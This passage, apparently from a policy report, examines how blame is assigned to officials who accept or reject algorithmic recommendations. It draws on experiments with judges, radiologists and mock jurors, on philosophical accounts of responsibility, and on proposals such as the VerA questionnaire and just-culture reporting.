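The German doctors are the closest this research comes to a professional forum. German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The doctors were more forgiving than either public, but they still rated a colleague who rejected the AI about half a point lower than one who accepted it. They came from four university hospitals and were not necessarily experienced court experts, but their answers suggest that an officer's fellow professionals could penalise her for rejecting a recommendation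 even if they are generally sympathetic to her.

Neither study included a doctor who worked without AI, so we can't tell from the ratings whether doctors were blamed less for accepting the advice or more for rejecting it.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

A study of radiologists did include that comparison. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed:

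- with no AI, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist;
- when the AI had missed the bleed too, 50 percent did;
- when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had still missed it, nearly 75 percent did.

The drop from 56 to 50 percent could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so an AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist no clear protection. The rise to nearly 75 percent is a large penalty for rejecting correct advice, and some radiologists fear it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of the 65 radiologists surveyed were worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

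The penalty depends on what jurors know about the software. Some of Bernstein's participants learned how often a scan that the AI calls clear actually contains a bleed. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, knowing this reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. A juror who learns that it sometimes misses a bleed may also conclude that this one was hard to see.

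Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up by the same team, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist read it twice.

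The second figure is close to the 56 percent for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion first, or simply for looking twice, and the experiment can't show which. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the bleed too.

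### Paying to punish

People can say that they blame someone without being willing to do anything about it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, therefore let participants give up some of their own points to punish someone. A first group chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Before choosing, some read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish option or the generous one. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish each choice. They could spend up to 20 points, and each point they spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

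On average, observers spent 5.4 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.3 points if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 if the person had rejected generous advice. Whether the advice came from a person or from AI made no detectable difference. The 1.8-point gap between following selfish advice and rejecting generous advice was worth about 21 pence to the person punished, who had earned £4.

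People who had been generous were punished less, but they too were punished slightly more if they had gone against the advice. Some participants seem to have disliked the defiance itself, even when it benefited the charity.

These results may not apply to an officer. The selfish players acted deliberately, and rejecting generous advice made their motives look worse. An officer who rejects a recommendation usually does so because she thinks it is wrong. If she is mistaken, people may question her competence without thinking she meant harm.

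### Why judges and doctors fare differently

The three studies that included a decision-maker without advice are the easiest to compare.

| Study | Who is judged | Measure | Followed bad advice | No advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues, first experiment | Judge | Blame compared with no advice, on a 100-point scale | +9 | 0 | +6 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, brain bleed | Radiologist | Share siding with the patient | 50% | 56% | Nearly 75% |
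| Leib and colleagues | Player dividing money | Points spent on punishment, out of 20 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

In all of them, anyone who rejected the advice had the right answer available. Observers seem to blame a radiologist heavily for rejecting it and a judge hardly at all.

One likely reason is that the mistakes were of different kinds. The bleed was visible on the scan, and the AI's detection of it showed that it could be found, whereas nobody could have seen a future car crash in a court file. The algorithm that recommended prison for a repeat drunk driver also told the judge little beyond the obvious. If this explanation is right, an officer would face more blame for rejecting a correct face match than for rejecting a correct forecast that someone will offend, because she could have checked the match by comparing the two pictures. No experiment has tested this.

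People may also expect different things from judges and radiologists. Ozer's participants wanted a judge to exercise judgement, and a judge who overrules an algorithm is visibly doing so. Patients mostly want a radiologist to detect whatever is present in the image, and may not care whether the radiologist or the algorithm spotted it first.

The questions also differed. Ozer and colleagues averaged ratings of blame on a scale, while Bernstein's participants had to decide whether the radiologist was liable. If many people are nearly undecided, a small change in how they see the radiologist can change many verdicts.

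Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm does not explain the difference. Ozer's participants responded to a probation officer much as they did to an algorithm. Leib's participants punished people equally after human and AI advice, though they held a decision-maker slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a person. When they divided 100 points of responsibility for a selfish choice, they gave about 38 to a human adviser and about 36 to an AI adviser if the decision-maker had followed the advice, but only about 16 to either if the decision-maker had rejected it.

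### Does handing the decision to a machine help?

Unlike the officer, the people who adopt a system decide whether to hand over part of the work at all. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied a simple version of that choice with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count. The substitute was another participant for one group and an algorithm of equal ability for the other. The computer then picked one puzzle, and a third person received extra money only if the chosen answer to it was correct. That person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4.

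The third person was usually generous even after a failure. In the group with human substitutes, participants received an average of 73 cents after their own answer failed and 83 cents after their substitute's failed, a difference that could easily be chance. In the group with the algorithm, they received an average of 85 cents after their own failure and €1.30 after the algorithm's. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

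The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The benefit of delegating was 44 cents with an algorithm and 10 cents with a person. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if it made no difference whether participants delegated to an algorithm or a person. Participants who delegated to the algorithm also received 32 cents more when it succeeded, though that difference was not statistically significant. The third person may have liked the decision to use an algorithm regardless of the outcome.

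Participants don't seem to have expected the algorithm to shield them from blame. About 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, a difference that was not statistically significant, and those who doubted their own answers were the most likely to delegate. An agency that automates a decision might escape some blame in the same way, but this experiment is weak evidence that it would. The experiment also has little bearing on an officer who sees a recommendation and makes the final decision herself.

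### How much blame reaches the organisation and the supplier

Few of these experiments could measure how much blame participants place on the organisation. Participants in the malpractice studies answered questions about the doctor, and the published results on the drunk driver concentrate on the judge and the advisers. Participants can hardly blame whoever bought the software or set its threshold if they never learn who that was.

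Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among an injured person, the company that deployed a generative AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's files. About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

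One participant first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the injured person, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI, then divided the blame again without the AI. If the company answers for its machine, it should have taken on the AI's share and risen to 55 percent. If all three remaining shares had grown in proportion, the company would have had about 47 percent and the user 41 percent. Instead, the participant lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the user's to 45 percent and the injured person's to 25 percent.

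In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share of the blame to the user or the injured person. Most of these participants kept the other shares in roughly the same proportions. But in 26 of the 95 responses the researchers could check, the user or the injured person received more than their proportional share.

An officer with a decision-support system is in roughly the user's position, and her agency is in roughly the company's. If the comparison holds, people will shift some of the blame from the software to her when they learn that software can't be liable. But the comparison is loose, because none of the four accidents involved a public official, and an officer who must use a system has less choice than someone who opens a chatbot.

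The supplier's share of the blame is even less certain. Nguyen and colleagues treat the company that deploys a system and the company that builds it as one party, reasoning that the two can settle their shares by contract. They cite an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite research by Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. A supplier might therefore do badly before a jury if the law allowed the case to reach one.

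### Supervisors, inquiries and real juries

The people who took these surveys read a short scenario and had no stake in it, but an officer's supervisor does. She may have recommended the software herself, or may have to explain to her own superiors why officers aren't using it. In Detroit, two police chiefs blamed investigators for mistaken arrests while defending or keeping facial recognition. Surveys of the public can't rule out that a supervisor might punish an officer for rejecting a recommendation when the public would have forgiven it.

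Unlike readers of a one-page story, official investigators can also spend months on a case, ask for the officer's notes and find out how often the system is wrong. The radiology results suggest that learning the error rate might make them more lenient than someone who has only read that the computer was right. But they may discover, for example, that the officer had rejected 40 other recommendations without giving reasons, which the story would leave out.

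Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case with each other. Tobia and colleagues point out that one expert would probably defend taking the AI's advice while another would attack it, and nobody knows which side jurors would tend to believe. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but lawyers on both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Real cases are only starting to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

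Average blame may also be the wrong measure for officials who fear publicity. A judge can lose her post because a newspaper and a few hundred angry people demand it, even if most voters think she made an understandable mistake. So few people would barely change the average in a national survey. Ozer's finding that the algorithm did not affect voting intentions is reassuring for a judge who faces an ordinary election, but less so for one whose superiors can reassign her after a week of bad headlines.

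In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,200 people about AI in policing, comparing, for example, its use by a local sheriff and by the FBI. This is the most relevant recent experiment for the police, but it measured trust in and support for these uses, not whom people would blame after an officer followed or rejected a recommendation.

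## When is it fair to hold the officer responsible?

Whether an officer deserves blame depends mainly on what she could control and what she knew or should have known. Survey participants can blame her, and her employer can protect her, regardless of whether she did anything wrong. An officer who receives a recommendation usually has some control over the case in front of her and almost none over the system. It is fair to blame her for ignoring evidence she had time to see, but not for a fault that someone could find only by comparing thousands of cases.

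### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible only if she acted freely enough (control) and was aware of what she was doing (knowledge), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). On one standard view, described in the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, control means that she could have acted otherwise.

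The invented border officer has that kind of control over the search, because she is free to wave through a car with a score of 82. But she could not have changed the score, the threshold of 75 or the number of cars in the queue, so how much control she had depends on what we are blaming her for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson recommends describing failures narrowly for this reason. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he observes that perhaps no individual caused all the environmental harm of a massive oil spill, but investigators may well find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the officer is not responsible for her agency's searches of thousands of innocent travellers each year, but she may be responsible for searching one driver after he showed her proof that the system had confused him with somebody else.

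It is often harder to say what she should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what could result from it and what else she could do. The officer knows she is searching a car and could let it go, but she may not know that the score is wrong, or that scores are often wrong for drivers like this one.

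Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is the person's own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, a gym employee presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. He may still be to blame if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. An officer who skipped the training session on false matches is in a similar position, but an officer whose agency never held one is not.

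Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she knew she was doing wrong when she caused it. Others reply that this would excuse too many people, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. The dispute matters for automation bias because an officer who has stopped looking for contrary evidence may not notice that she has stopped. She is probably blameless on Zimmerman's view, but she may be at fault on the other view if she could reasonably have been expected to notice. Her agency has less of an excuse, because automation bias is well known and managers have time to plan for it.

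### Responsibility without the power to match

Adensamer and colleagues describe three ways in which a new decision-support system can leave someone responsible for more than she controls.

An officer may get new tasks without the training for them. A caseworker who used to assess individual files now has to question the output of a complicated computer system, which takes different knowledge. Her employer may also expect her to work faster. Adensamer and colleagues argue that if she has no effective way to question the system, she cannot take responsibility for its results.

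An officer may also lack the authority to correct the system. An employer can hold a caseworker accountable if she illegally discriminates in her own decisions. But if the discrimination comes from a system that her employer requires her to use, and she has been given no way to examine the model or its data, Adensamer and colleagues conclude that she is not accountable for it, because "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making."

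An organisation may never settle who is responsible for what. Managers choose the system, developers build it, other staff maintain the data, an auditor tests it and a caseworker signs the decision. Each can assume that someone else is checking whether the system wrongly refuses disabled applicants. This is called a responsibility vacuum, and an applicant may discover it only when she tries to complain and nobody will answer for her case.

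Adensamer and colleagues assert their principle about scope more than they argue for it, but it follows fairly directly from the requirement of control. Deciding what counts as scope is difficult. A caseworker who is free to reject any recommendation has complete scope on paper, so on that reading the principle would excuse hardly anyone. Requiring a thorough understanding of the model would excuse nearly everyone, since even people who work with such models professionally struggle to understand them, as Kolkman found in research that Adensamer and colleagues cite. A more useful test is what the caseworker could have found out about this case, and done about it, in the time she had.

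### One official's bias and a system's bias

Officials can be prejudiced even without software. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call this "retail bias" and contrast it with the "wholesale bias" of a system that many officials use. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously prefers people with asymmetrical eyebrows. She handles 12 cases a day, 250 days a year, so her prejudice can affect about 3,000 people a year. An applicant who has heard about her might be able to see someone else.

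If a computer system has the same bias and the organisation requires all its caseworkers to use the system, the bias can affect up to 900,000 people a year across 30 offices with an average of ten caseworkers each. None of those people can avoid it by asking for another caseworker.

These figures include everyone whose case the bias could affect, though most of them would probably get the same decision without it. The comparison also assumes that, without software, the other 299 caseworkers would be fair, or at least prejudiced in different directions. Sometimes they would share a prejudice, and a good system could reduce it. In Allegheny County, however, the workers' decisions more than halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced.

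The difference in scale also affects who could have noticed the problem. Suppose that one applicant in ten has a particular eyebrow shape, and that the system wrongly refuses 4 percent of these applicants but only 2 percent of everyone else. A caseworker who always follows the recommendation sees about 300 of them a year and wrongly refuses 12, six more than she would without the bias. She is very unlikely to notice six extra mistakes among 3,000 decisions, especially since nobody tells her which refusals were mistakes. Across the organisation, the bias adds 1,800 wrongful refusals a year. An analyst who checked a large enough sample could find that pattern, but only the organisation can ask for the analysis.

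The caseworker is not to blame for failing to see the pattern, but she could still be to blame for a particular refusal if the file in front of her plainly showed that the applicant qualified.

### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, in which a person formally decides but in practice only approves what the system proposes. They amount to a checklist of what an officer needs for a decision to be her own. The right-hand column applies them to the invented border officer, with some details added.

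| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation | The officer at the booth |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has little time for the task | She has 30 seconds for each car |
| Qualification | She has little training for this task | She took a half-day course on reading the screen |
| Liability | She carries heavy legal liability if the system fails | Her name is on every search, and drivers can sue her |
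| Support | She gets little help with demanding or distressing work | She returns to the booth straight after a bad search |
| Adaptation | She has to adapt to the system, rather than the reverse | She must pick her reason for a rejection from a fixed list |
| Information | She cannot see everything relevant | She sees the score but not what produced it |
| Agency | She lacks authority to change the outcome, or hardly ever uses it | She may reject any recommendation, and rejected 4 of the last 200 |

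The border officer does badly on nearly all of Wagner's criteria, although the law leaves the decision to her. Her agency could help by showing her the reasons for each score and letting her send doubtful cars to a side lane, where a colleague has ten minutes for each. Wagner doesn't say how much weight each criterion should have or how many an arrangement must fail to count as quasi-automated, so the list is better for comparing two ways of running a border crossing than for classifying a borderline case.

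The liability criterion is the oddest of the seven. Wagner reasons that the more legal liability an organisation assigns to the human operator, the more likely it is that she is there to take the blame if the system fails. But a surgeon also carries heavy liability, and this doesn't suggest that the hospital hired him as a scapegoat, because he controls the operation. Wagner also says that people with greater agency would have to accept greater liability. The two claims are consistent if the warning sign is liability out of proportion to the person's time, training, information and authority, rather than heavy liability alone.

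The criterion works better if it also includes discipline and public blame, since employers nearly always pay the compensation. Wagner bases his statement that European police officers are personally liable on conversations with people who had negotiated or were implementing the rules on passenger records, and he cites no cases.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash and absorbs the force that would otherwise reach the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility even though she had limited control over what happened. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at a person's expense.

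One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let the cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the core. Newspapers soon reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

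Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account focused on the last people to touch the controls and neglected those who had designed the control room and put off the repairs. An officer who sees only a score of 82 is in some ways like an operator who sees only that the tank is full.

Official rules can encourage this. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and they have kept that wording for decades while autopilots took over more of the flying. The Canadian border agency's statement that the officer decides whether to refer a traveller has a similar effect. It is accurate, but it leaves out how much of the judgement took place before the traveller reached the booth.

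Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who said they felt pain. The public also heard about the accidents only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident. Police officers are exposed to this risk because the arresting officer's name is available at once, while it can take months to learn why the software picked the wrong face.

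Elish chose a few famous accidents to explain an idea, so her paper cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. It is also about public perception, mainly in the United States, rather than who wins in court. The Detroit arrests fit her description in part, since both police chiefs blamed the investigators. But the detective in Porcha Woodruff's case could have asked why the woman in the video did not look pregnant when Woodruff was eight months pregnant, so an officer who takes too much of the blame can still deserve some of it.

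### Is nobody responsible, or are too many people?

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed for what a machine does. Normally, he says, anyone who operates a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual did not allow for. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In his example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's staff could have predicted this. If it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control, nobody can be blamed for the loss, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

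The problem of many hands is nearly the opposite. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) applied it to government. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, illustrates it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a light to warn the captain. Several people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out how much each was responsible for.

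A good investigation can make progress on a problem of many hands, because there are facts to discover about who did what. It could not close a true responsibility gap, because there would be no culprit to find. A responsibility vacuum arises when an organisation fails to assign duties, and the organisation can prevent it by assigning them before it introduces the system.

Most of the systems that officers use have a many-hands problem and little or no responsibility gap. Spain's VioGén adds up fixed weights and Britain's IPIC applies written rules, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct programs of that kind. He worried most about self-learning systems, which the EU's Court of Justice has ruled out for screening passenger records. A model trained once on old cases is harder to explain than a list of rules, but people still selected the cases, tested the model or failed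 to, and set the threshold.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a learning machine need not create a responsibility gap either. A driver who knows he has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure has no control over the car at that moment, but many people would still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. On this argument, whoever knowingly uses an unpredictable machine is responsible for the kinds of harm they could have foreseen, even if they didn't think about them, because they should have. A gap could remain only where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Wrongful searches and missed dangers are among the most foreseeable results of using a risk score.

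However, the argument depends on the user having chosen to use the system. The chapter's examples of users are a military commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. The border officer did not choose the indicator and cannot do her job without it. The person most like the epileptic driver is the official who chose to adopt the system, knowing it would sometimes be wrong.

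Thompson objects to holding only the agency responsible, because this makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did. He criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individuals. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Anyone who wanted to redesign the jobs involved could not tell from the report which ones had failed.

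Thompson also accepts that individuals' shares of responsibility may not add up to responsibility for the whole outcome. Investigators can identify every mistake that led to a disaster and still find that the harm is far greater than anything the people who made those mistakes could fairly answer for.

### The case for holding officers responsible

Officers hold powers that most employees do not. A border officer can detain a traveller, and a detective can handcuff a man in front of his daughters. The people they stop cannot walk away, and they depend on the officer to notice when something is obviously wrong and stop, because nobody else involved in the decision will meet them. The officer can fulfil this duty without understanding the software, since she needs only to compare two photographs or notice that the man in front of her is eight inches taller than the suspect.

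"The system told me to" also resembles "I was following orders", which has limited force as a legal defence. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court accepts obedience as a defence to a war crime only if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A mistaken search is far less serious than a war crime, but the same reasoning applies. An officer usually has no legal duty to follow a recommendation, so her excuse is weaker than a soldier's.

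But the officer might mean "the system told me *that* he was dangerous", which is a claim about evidence. A doctor who relies on a laboratory result is trusting a source she has good reason to think reliable, not obeying it. If the result is wrong, we blame the laboratory unless something should have made her doubt it. An officer deserves the same allowance when her agency has told her the system is accurate and she sees nothing to contradict that. She loses it once she has reason to doubt the system, for instance because the last five matches from the same camera were all wrong.

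Holding the officer responsible may also make her more careful. Adensamer and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and showed less automation bias. An officer who knows that nobody will question her about a search has less reason to check carefully. This supports asking her what she checked, but not punishing her for every bad outcome, which would give her a reason to do whatever looks safest on paper.

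Even Adensamer and Klausner, who developed the idea of the responsibility vacuum, hesitate when it comes to the police. They note that it is already very hard to fight discriminatory treatment by the police or to discipline the officers involved, and they find it "especially worrying" to move personal responsibility even further away from the individual. An officer who has always stopped more young Black men than the evidence justified would have a better excuse if a score happened to agree with his prejudice, even though he would have as much control over each stop as before.

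Adensamer and Klausner leave this tension largely unresolved, but their own principle partly resolves it. Under that principle, an officer does not have to answer for how the model works, because she cannot examine it. She is still responsible if she treats two people with the same score differently, or searches a man roughly when the system recommended only a search, since those decisions were entirely hers.

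### A share that grows with time, information and authority

An officer's share of responsibility should grow with the time she had, the information she could see and the authority she had to act on it. More of one doesn't make up for too little of another, so whichever she has least of should limit how much we blame her. An hour is of little use if she can see only a score, and a full file doesn't help if she has 12 seconds to read it. Even with enough time and information, she isn't responsible for an outcome she had no power to change.

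The word "share" is slightly misleading, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided. If an agency bought a system without testing it and an officer then ignored clear proof that a match was wrong, the agency's carelessness does not reduce hers. Although courts have to divide compensation into percentages, people making a moral judgement don't have to divide blame that way.

The Spanish police who dealt with Stefany González Escarraman met all three conditions to a considerable degree. They had about a month, strong evidence that she was in danger and the authority to raise the risk level. It is fair to hold them substantially responsible for leaving it unchanged, even though the ministry paid the compensation. Officers were almost certainly not allowed to lower a score, so if her score had been too high and had led to needless restrictions on an innocent man, the people who wrote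 that rule would be responsible.

Canada's targeting officers can search databases before deciding whether to flag a passenger, so they should answer for more than the airport colleague who receives the flag. The manager who set the invented threshold of 75 should answer for still more, even though her name is not on any search record. She had months to decide, could have asked for the error rates and could have changed the number at any time.

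## What arrangements would let officers reject a recommendation and keep someone answerable?

An officer is more likely to reject a bad recommendation if doing so leaves her no worse off than accepting it. But if her agency promises never to blame anyone, a driver she searched for no good reason can hold nobody to account. Several proposals try to deal with both problems, some by changing the officer's paperwork or screen and others by giving more duties to the people who chose the system. Much of the evidence comes from students doing simulated tasks, so an agency that adopts one of these proposals should also plan to test it.

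### Mapping responsibility before the system arrives

Adensamer and colleagues developed a questionnaire called VerA with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. An organisation fills it in before introducing a decision-support system, to check that the people who will be responsible have the powers they need. It has five blocks of questions:

1. Who is involved? The user lists people and groups, and "nobody" is always available as an answer.
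2. Who does each task? The tasks are deciding to introduce the system, developing it, fitting it into existing work, using it, securing it, managing the data and evaluating the results.
3. Who has to solve problems and bear the consequences? The problems are missed targets, poor integration into existing work, data-protection complaints, security breaches and incorrect use.
4. Who has the authority to halt the system, change how staff use it, correct the database or order security measures?
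5. Which people and groups can communicate with each other, and how can they complain internally?

The tool compares the answers and gives up to six kinds of warning. Suppose the head of benefits at a welfare agency has decided to introduce a fraud score, which a supplier develops. The IT unit manages the data, handles security and will evaluate the results. The agency makes caseworkers responsible for incorrect use and for complaints about wrong data, but only the IT unit can correct a record and only the head of benefits can halt the system. With a few more gaps in these arrangements, the agency would receive all six warnings.

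| Warning | What causes it in the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a necessary task | Nobody has the job of fitting the score into existing procedures |
| The evaluator is not independent | The IT unit evaluates a system whose data and security it manages |
| Someone is responsible for another person's task | Caseworkers answer for data complaints, but the IT unit manages the data |
| Nobody is responsible for a problem | Nobody answers for the score missing its targets |
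| Someone is responsible without the necessary authority | Caseworkers answer for data complaints but cannot correct a record or halt the system |
| A channel is missing | Caseworkers have no way to report errors to the IT unit |

Suppose a claimant gets a high score because the database still lists a flat she sold years ago. She shows the caseworker the contract of sale, and the caseworker rejects the recommendation to stop her benefits but cannot correct the database. The same recommendation therefore appears at the next review, perhaps to a colleague who has never seen the contract. When the claimant complains, the first caseworker has to answer for the database error.

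The agency could let caseworkers correct such entries, or it could make the IT unit responsible for data complaints. Caseworkers would probably correct errors faster for the claimant, while central control protects better against careless or dishonest changes. Either way, caseworkers need a way to reach the IT unit, and someone on duty should be able to suspend the score when the same error keeps appearing.

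VerA puts pressure mainly on managers, who have to put a name beside each duty while changes are still easy to make. Adensamer and colleagues planned to test it in case studies but shelved them because of the pandemic. Instead, they discussed it with academic experts and representatives of Austrian employees and employers, who could judge whether it seemed practical but not whether it prevents disputes. An agency can also remove a warning by editing the form. If the agency enters "caseworkers" beside the power to halt the system, the form doesn't show whether a caseworker would dare to use that power. The questions about authority concern the whole system, so the answers don't show whether an officer has ten minutes or 12 seconds for each case.

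### Asking for reasons both ways

Britain's IPIC makes caseworkers explain why they reject a recommendation for a return, but not why they accept one. According to Adensamer and colleagues, an Austrian tool for job centres had the same feature, and the time staff spent on objections left them less time for each job seeker. The simplest remedy is to require as much effort to accept a recommendation as to reject it.

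The time officers spend explaining rejections depends on how much explanation the agency requires. If the caseworker with seven hours for 60 recommendations rejects one in five and spends five extra minutes explaining each rejection, the explanations take one of those seven hours.

| Rule | Average time per case | Cases in seven hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute explanation for rejections only | 8 minutes | 52 |
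| Five-minute explanation for every decision | 12 minutes | 35 |
| One-minute note for every decision | 8 minutes | 52 |
| Five-minute explanation for a random fifth of decisions | 8 minutes | 52 |

Requiring an officer to explain every decision in full would cut her output by a third. Requiring a short note on every decision, or a full explanation for a random sample, would take no more time than a rule that demands more writing for rejections, and she could no longer save time by accepting the recommendation. The software should select the sample after she records her choice but before the decision takes effect. She then can't avoid the writing by choosing one answer, and she can still change her mind if she finds she has no good reason for her choice.

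Requiring the same paperwork for acceptances and rejections removes only part of the pressure to accept. In the earlier calculation, paperwork raised how sure the officer had to be before rejecting from 80 to 90 percent, so equal paperwork would only bring that back to 80. But written reasons for acceptances also make a careless acceptance easier to discover. If a mistaken acceptance became as bad for her as a mistaken rejection, she would reject any recommendation she thought was more likely wrong than right.

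Giving reasons for accepting a recommendation could easily become a formality. After a week, the caseworker may be pasting "consistent with file" into every box. A factual question, such as which document she relied on, is harder to answer without checking the file, though somebody still has to read the answers. An agency with little time could ask for reasons mainly where acceptance would do the most harm, such as a removal or the end of a benefit.

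The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 guidance paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, mentions that operators might have to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but doesn't mention explaining why they accepted one.

### Protecting people who report mistakes

Aviation has a legal rule for getting staff to admit mistakes. Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report certain safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. They can also report other problems voluntarily. The regulation is based on "just culture", in which employers do not punish frontline staff for decisions that match their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

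The regulation forbids employers from treating staff worse because of what they, or a colleague, disclosed in a report. Authorities may use reports to improve safety but not to assign blame. Subject to its national criminal law, a state should not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it learned of only because someone reported it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone plainly and seriously disregarded an obvious risk and failed profoundly to take the care the job required, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety.

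A similar rule for border officers would make it safer to report that the last five face matches from one camera were wrong, or that an officer had searched a driver despite doubting the score. Officers would also need a working channel for these reports. Staff using Britain's Helios platform had no dedicated system for reporting errors. The agency can learn little from a single mistaken search, but 50 reports might reveal a fault in the data.

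Coercive powers are a harder case than flying, though. A pilot who conceals a dangerous fault risks her own life along with the passengers', but when a border officer conceals one, nearly all the harm falls on the traveller, who has his own claim to an explanation. An injured passenger on an international flight usually doesn't have to prove that the pilot was at fault, because the airline is liable up to a set amount regardless of fault. A man arrested on a bad match may need to prove what the detective knew, and a confidential report could contain that evidence.

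An officer could also describe a prejudiced search as an honest mistake. The exception for wilful misconduct would apply in principle, but intentions are hard to prove, and police discipline is already weak.

A version for officers could therefore protect what an officer reports without protecting the decision she made. Her employer could not punish her for what she disclosed, but courts and complaints bodies could still use the score, the video and her original notes. The agency would also have to tell the person affected about a serious error and compensate him without making him prove the officer was at fault. This would reduce the deviation penalty at work, but it would help much less with a judge's fear of a newspaper campaign, since employment rules don't bind journalists or voters.

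### Saying nothing when the case is uncertain

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation. An official who fears the penalty for a mistaken rejection then has nothing to reject, so she can use what she knows. She also learns from the lack of a recommendation that the case is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous.

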